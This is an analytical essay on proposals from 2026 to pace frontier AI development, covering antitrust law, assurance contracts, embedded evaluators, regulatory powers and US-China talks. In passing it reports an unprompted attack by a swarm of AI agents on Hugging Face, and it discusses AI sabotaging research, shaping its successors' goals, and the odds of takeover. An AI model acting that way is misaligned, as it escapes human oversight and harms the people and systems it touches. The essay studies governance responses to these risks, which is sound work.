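US officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that companies asking for both regulation and an exemption want "barriers to entry". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who oversees the DOJ's antitrust work, offered to meet any lab with a concern, and that the department was considering new guidance.

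Woodward referred to a 2014 statement in which the agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq notes that the statement doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

The companies have asked for different things. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver for safety conversations, which wouldn't allow companies to agree on how fast to develop. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already working together on safety and needed no waiver to talk about it. But in October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

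Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or quick answers to requests for business review letters. One objected to weighing safety against competition at all, arguing that agencies have no expertise in it and might then have to consider many other social goals. The DOJ issued AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' compliance programmes, which is a separate issue from agreements between competitors.

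### The position in the European Union

EU law bans agreements that restrict competition and makes them void, under Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Alaga and Schuett warn that a joint commitment to pause, or even developers telling each other about their plans to pause, could violate this ban.

Article 101(3) allows restrictive agreements that promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and do not allow the firms to eliminate competition. A short pause after a failed test might meet the first three conditions if a court counted safer models as progress. The fourth would be harder to meet if all the leading developers took part.

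The EU also exempts whole categories of joint research, but it does so because joint research should bring new products to market sooner, whereas a pause delays them. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission recently adopted guidance on dominant companies that shut out competitors. The guidance could matter if a leading developer excluded rivals from a safety scheme, but it doesn't address joint pauses.

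### Promises that bind only together

An assurance contract is a promise that takes effect only once enough others have made it. In the penalty game at f = 0.5, two firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both sign a contract to pace, each gets 5. If only one signs, the contract doesn't take effect, so both race and each gets 1.5. A firm therefore loses nothing by signing if its rival refuses, whereas it would get 0 if it paced alone. The contract still needs enforcement once it takes effect, because a firm could then get 5.5 by breaking it.

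With more than two firms, it matters how many must sign before the contract takes effect. If two of three are enough, each may hope that the other two will sign while it keeps racing. If all three must sign, no firm can stay out while the others are bound, but any one of them can block the contract.

Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. An assurance contract would set the same condition but make the promise binding. If companies made such a contract with each other, it would be an agreement between competitors and carry the legal risks of one.

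A proposal from May 2026 applies the idea to AI researchers instead. Each would pledge to stop improving AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough others across the leading labs made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or work only on safety. A website would show how many people had pledged at each lab, without naming the labs, so that participants could see when the required number was close. A survey would come first, to find out under what conditions researchers would act. The proposal is modeled on synthetic biologists' decision to stop their own work on "mirror life", organisms made of mirror-image molecules.

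A researcher who wants the halt may still prefer that others bear the cost. Suppose the halt is worth V to a researcher, walking out costs C, and extra participants make no difference once the trigger is met. The researcher's pledge changes the outcome only if the total would otherwise have been exactly one short, but it costs C whenever the trigger is met. Pledging is therefore worthwhile only if

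chance that the pledge was decisive, given that the trigger is met > C/V.

If that chance is 1 in 50, the halt must be worth more than 50 times the personal sacrifice it requires. Someone who believes a halt could prevent a catastrophe might well value it that highly. In practice, extra participants would also help by slowing the labs further.

The proposal faces considerable practical obstacles. The organizers have to confirm that participants work at a lab without revealing their identities to their employer, and the proposal offers no risk-free way to do this. Participants could lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse consequences. Participants who change jobs would have to withdraw their pledges, and anyone could keep working when the trigger was met.

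A walkout would also achieve less if progress depended more on computing power and data than on researchers. One reader estimated that the less cautious labs were two to five months behind the leader, so a year-long halt would need staff at those labs to join.

US antitrust law exempts some organizing by workers, but it isn't clear that the exemption would cover a walkout meant to slow research rather than improve pay or conditions. According to Mondaq, agencies can explain how they interpret the existing exemption but can't create a new one.

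### Honest testers and incumbents

A pause rule may punish the firms that test most carefully. Suppose firms A and B have equally dangerous models, but A's tests detect the danger 90 percent of the time and B's only 30 percent, so A fails three times as often. If only the failing firm has to stop, A has good reason to weaken its tests.

A joint pause reduces this penalty. Under the odds in Gan's model of competing labs, one of three equal labs would see its chance of winning the prize fall from 33 to 28 percent if it paused alone for three months, but its chance would stay at 33 percent if all three paused. The firm that failed still suffers bad publicity and may be the last to restart.

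Alaga and Schuett argue that the threat of a pause would encourage firms to invest in safety and share what they learn, since one firm's failed test would stop them all. But the same threat gives every firm an interest in lenient tests. A shared auditor can resist the pressure for leniency better than the firms can, provided the firms can't replace it when they dislike its results.

Another objection is that the scheme could protect the companies already in the lead. A leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors while it went on selling its existing models. A lagging company might do the same to gain time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett reply that open testing and whistleblower protection would make such deception risky, because several teams would have to keep the secret.

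New competitors also worry about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few companies writing them "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. ProMarket raises a similar concern about Project Glasswing, a security coalition whose members can use an advanced model to protect their systems before their rivals can. That advantage might itself lead to antitrust claims.

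A scheme could meet part of this objection by admitting any developer on equal terms and letting an independent body set the thresholds. ICLE recommends favourable legal treatment for safety standards that meet similar conditions. Alaga and Schuett would also apply the scheme only to frontier models, so a small company could keep working on less capable ones. But it would have to stop if it came close to the leaders during a pause, so even a fairly run pause would help preserve their lead while it lasted.

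## The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI, and what governments can order

A government can order competing AI developers to slow down together, which antitrust law might stop them from agreeing to do themselves. In the second half of 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for tools to slow development, Amodei set out steps towards using them, and a group of forecasters drafted rules that the US government could apply.

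### The employees' letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that the companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to back joint work with other countries on technical and institutional ways to deliberately slow the most advanced AI development.

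The letter contains no rule. It doesn't specify the level of capability at which developers should slow down, who would enforce this, or the condition for speeding up again. Notebookcheck describes the letter as "explicitly not a stop".

This restraint allowed people with quite different views to sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thought humanity had to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute focused on extinction risk from AI, complained that the wording played down the danger. By one early count, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, and they included several chief scientists. The letter is good evidence that many senior insiders want the option of slowing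 down, but it doesn't show how many would support any particular rule.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down now. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in July, without being asked, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

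He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models, and he believes that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, similar to an employee's.
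2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously the problem of verifying compliance.

Pacing in this sense lets a company keep training its models, but the company can release them only after the evaluators confirm that it has taken "adequate time" to align and safeguard them. People could disagree about how much time is adequate.

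In November Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and pacing of frontier AI. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei meant these as a minimum and opposed a federal law that would broadly override state laws. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although his company was postponing a training run.

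### Four rules for the US frontier

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, a week after the letter. The paper argues that the US government could start with almost no preparation by using the simplest of four rules, then move to better ones as it became able to enforce them.

- **A temporary pause.** Companies must spend all their computing power on serving customers, which leaves none for training.
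- **Minimum shares of computing power.** For example, companies must spend at least 70 percent on customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish.
- **An age limit on AI used for research.** Companies may use a model to develop new AI only if its training ended at least, say, nine months earlier.
- **A risk limit.** Outside assessors estimate the danger each company creates, and the company must stay below a ceiling, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

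The second and third rules are alternatives. Under the second, a company would have only 5 percent of its computing power left for making its models more capable. The project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of computing power would. In Gan's model of three competing labs, limiting capability research to 10 percent at every lab lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 52 percent, before counting any benefit from extra safety research.

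Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the project would make companies publish the code and results of any research they label as safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that did capability research under that label would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. Companies might also try to evade the 70 percent minimum by supplying AI to an outside firm and buying back the training data the firm produced. The project would ban both such purchases and training on customer data.

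The age limit would let the public use a model before its developer could use it for research. A company that finished a model in January could sell it immediately but couldn't use it to build the next one until October. The limit would also delay when AI became capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

The project regards the risk limit as the best rule if governments can run it well. The other rules slow development mostly in its early stages, whereas under a risk limit assessors could demand more caution later, when the danger is greater and researchers have better AI to help them. Assessors could also reward a company for choosing a safer design. But their estimates would be subjective. Companies would press them to find little risk, and a government could use a harsh assessment to punish a company it disliked.

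A monthly limit can also allow a high total risk. The project aims to lower the risk of an AI takeover from 75 percent at full speed to about 40 percent, with three companies each averaging about 1 percent a month. If the companies' monthly risks are independent, the total risk is 42 percent over 18 months, but 60 percent if the slowdown stretches the same work over 30 months. Keeping the total at 40 percent over 30 months would require a monthly limit of about 0.57 percent per company.

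The project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by roughly the time companies would rather dismiss all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for this milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to begin aggressive measures now, but all favour a moderate trial. If a government waited until everyone agreed that the milestone had arrived, more dangerous milestones might already have passed.

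| | Employees' letter | Amodei | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to observe | Acceleration of AI research, with no set level | Safety of models and of the way companies train them | Capability, use of computing power, age of research models, or estimated risk |
| Action | Develop tools for pacing | Take longer over safety, then agree on standards and speed limits | A pause, then one or more of the other rules |
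| Enforcer | Not specified | Companies and evaluators at first, then governments | US government, with outside auditors |
| How development speeds up again | Not specified | Evaluators confirm that safeguards are adequate | Regulators loosen the limits after new measurements, good safety evidence or a Chinese advance |

### What embedded evaluators see and report

Most of these rules would work only if somebody outside the company knew what was happening inside it. Anthropic began its version of the first step on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company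 can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The evaluators can see much of this information and publish their conclusions instead.

The evaluators can't see customer data or privileged exchanges with lawyers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also generally withholds its models' architecture, because the evaluators may work for other companies too. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only passages that fall into narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can tell the public if it thinks the cuts go too far. The dispute over METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed that even limited redactions can hide the forecasts a threshold depends on.

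Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosafety organisation at the lowest level, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator at the highest level.

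Altman promised that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI had not yet done so by mid-October. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had also agreed to independent assessments, but their pledge did not require giving evaluators the same access as employees.

Before the terms were public, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, lacked independence and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR's right to publish without approval answers part of this criticism, but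 it doesn't solve the staffing problem or stop Anthropic from ending the arrangement.

Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that banks get bigger teams with rotating staff. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. METR also lacks the legal authority that bank examiners have and can only publish its findings.

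Evaluators are useful against a secret sprint even if the company can dismiss them. If it dismissed them before sprinting, rivals would notice and be warned. If METR stayed and discovered a sprint, it would have to publish quickly, because a delay in reporting can be enough to undo restraint. But evaluators can't stop a company that races openly and accepts the criticism.

### What governments can order

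The US government has already forced companies to withdraw or delay models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and users lost access for several weeks. Anthropic could comply only by switching off its models for everybody, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, Fortune (2026) reported.

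Fortune describes these interventions as having "few rules or transparency". They have great force but are a poor commitment device, because a firm can't count on its rival facing the same penalty if officials decide case by case and don't publish their reasons. The orders also restricted access to models, which doesn't by itself stop a company from training the next one.

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to reduce a serious risk from a general-purpose model, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

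This power covers the EU market only. The Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on sale, so the Commission can make a company scale back deployment but can't order it to pause training. The company could keep developing the model and sell it outside the EU.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also open talks with a company about a systemic risk and, if the company offers measures to reduce it, make that offer legally binding. This is closer to a true commitment device, because the company could no longer rewrite its promise alone, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. But the procedure addresses the risks of one company's model and doesn't bind its competitors.

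US state laws mostly require AI companies to disclose information. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires them to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 covers disclosure and audits. Neither the RAISE Act nor SB 315 limits the speed of development. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives its voluntary promises some legal force, but the company may change the framework if it publishes its reasons.

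The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, has no legal force. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers of control:

- systems to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team to check that those systems work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
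- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

The signatories came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company can choose its own. Trump called the document "morally binding". A company that broke it would risk some embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law, since the text allows its steps to be made compulsory later.

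| Instrument | Legally binding | What it requires | Can it compel a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes | Licences or restrictions on access to models | Yes, of access |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Safety measures for general-purpose models | Yes, of sales in the EU, but not of training |
| New York and Illinois laws | Yes | Disclosure or audits | No |
| White House Accord | No | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No |

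None of these instruments gives a government a clear rule for pausing training at all leading developers. Congress could create one, but it would have to choose an observable trigger. The AI Futures Project's shares of computing power might be easier to write into law than Amodei's "adequate time".

### Talks between the United States and China

A US law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. In June 2026 OpenAI called for an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September the United States and China took the smaller step of agreeing on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, with the next exchange due by November.

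Prompt reports might keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they don't limit development. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends using the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. States could hide more than companies can, so the AI Futures Project thinks a treaty would need checks on hardware, such as devices that monitor the network connections in data centres. It also warns that unused computing power could pile up during a long slowdown and make development extremely fast if the treaty collapsed.

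Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve each state's own interest. In their model, a state's willingness to pause depends on the harm from losing control, the advantage of winning, the size of the lead and the uncertainty of the technology. The table uses their formulas with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner has raced, and gives the harm as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

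| Situation | A mutual pause is stable above | A mutual race is stable up to |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, and a safe loser gets 30 percent of the winner's benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal states, winner takes all, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner takes all, but one state starts with a 73 percent chance of winning | 2.8 | 4.3 |

Sharing the benefits makes a pause easier because losing is less bad. Greater uncertainty also makes it easier, since the extra speed from racing is less likely to decide who wins. A lead makes the state that holds it abandon a race at a lower level of harm, but the state behind needs more reason to join a pause. If the leader has a 90 percent chance of winning and the harm is between about 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses while the other state races.

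*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Amodei would combine pacing with tight controls on selling advanced chips to China. The controls would give the United States more time to slow down safely. They might also make China less willing to slow down too, unless both governments feared a catastrophe enough.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that conditions for a moratorium look limited at present, but they think fear of losing control is growing. They cite polls, expert statements and government action, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the political trend is less steady than they suggest. Self-interest alone is also not enough, because each state must be able to tell whether the other has paused, and the model assumes that it can.

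### Objections and replies

Roussel and colleagues quote James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that a US moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Trump's position is similar. The Associated Press reported in September that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that Trump's terms for the companies are to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

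Muhammad Amir's essay for the Australian Institute of International Affairs applies the objection about China even to a limited pause with agreed thresholds. Each country would have to give up an advantage today without knowing whether its rival had done the same. Inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant, but AI depends on data, algorithms and people spread across the world. Amir also doubts that controls can contain the technology. After the United States restricted chip sales, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produced advanced chips that the restrictions were meant to block. He would concentrate on rules that benefit each country whatever its rival does, such as human control over lethal weapons and direct communication in a crisis.

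The AI Futures Project replies that the United States has enough of a lead over China to slow down for a limited time. It puts that lead at 4 to 8 months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms and would have less to copy or steal. A slowdown would also give US companies time to improve their security, which the project considers too weak to keep out a determined state.

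This reply depends heavily on the one-year estimate. If China could catch up in six months, a nine-month pause would let it take the lead. A government could lower that risk by starting with a shorter pause and measuring Chinese progress before extending it, if it could measure that progress at all.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, prefers audits within each company. He called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in each lab's technology, in a statement quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. On this view, a company that can show its models are safe has no reason to wait for others. The employees who signed the letter would reply that competition affects how much evidence a company demands of itself. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes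 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

Musk supports Amodei's call but doubts that research will slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. That would reduce misuse by customers, but rivals would go longer without seeing what a company had built.

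The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz speaks for the companies that might have to obey rules designed around the leading AI developers. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), he and Marc Andreessen argue that bad government policy is the biggest threat to technology start-ups. They wrote before the pacing debate, but their concern applies to it because large companies can more easily afford auditors and lawyers and have more influence over the details of a rule.

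The AI Futures Project would apply its limits only to frontier companies, so most start-ups would be exempt. But limiting each frontier company to the same percentage of its computing power would preserve existing advantages. If each may use 5 percent for capability research, a company with ten times the computing power of another can still do ten times as much research. A regulator could instead set a fixed maximum for each company. This would let smaller companies catch up, but it would also put more competitors near the frontier, which makes a race more dangerous in several of the models.

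The economist Tyler Cowen makes the third objection, that delay can also do harm. In a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History*, he argues that radical change is coming with or without AI, so we cannot keep things as they are. In his view, advanced AI could bring immense benefits, help with other dangers and prolong American leadership, while waiting might only mean that China faces the problem of controlling AI first, and on its own terms.

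Amodei accepts that delaying AI can lead to deaths. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI would save 5 million lives a year, a year's delay would mean 5 million more deaths, or about 0.06 percent of the 8 billion people alive today. Counting only those people, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.06 percentage points. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is even moderately likely, and that a year of safety work would help, will easily favor the delay. Cowen would dispute that anyone can make such a forecast, or that waiting would lower the danger.

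It is also uncertain how fast AI will improve itself. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but are less sure how much this would accelerate capabilities. The age limit on research models suits that uncertainty better than a fixed pause, because the more AI contributes to research, the more companies are slowed by having to use nine-month-old models.
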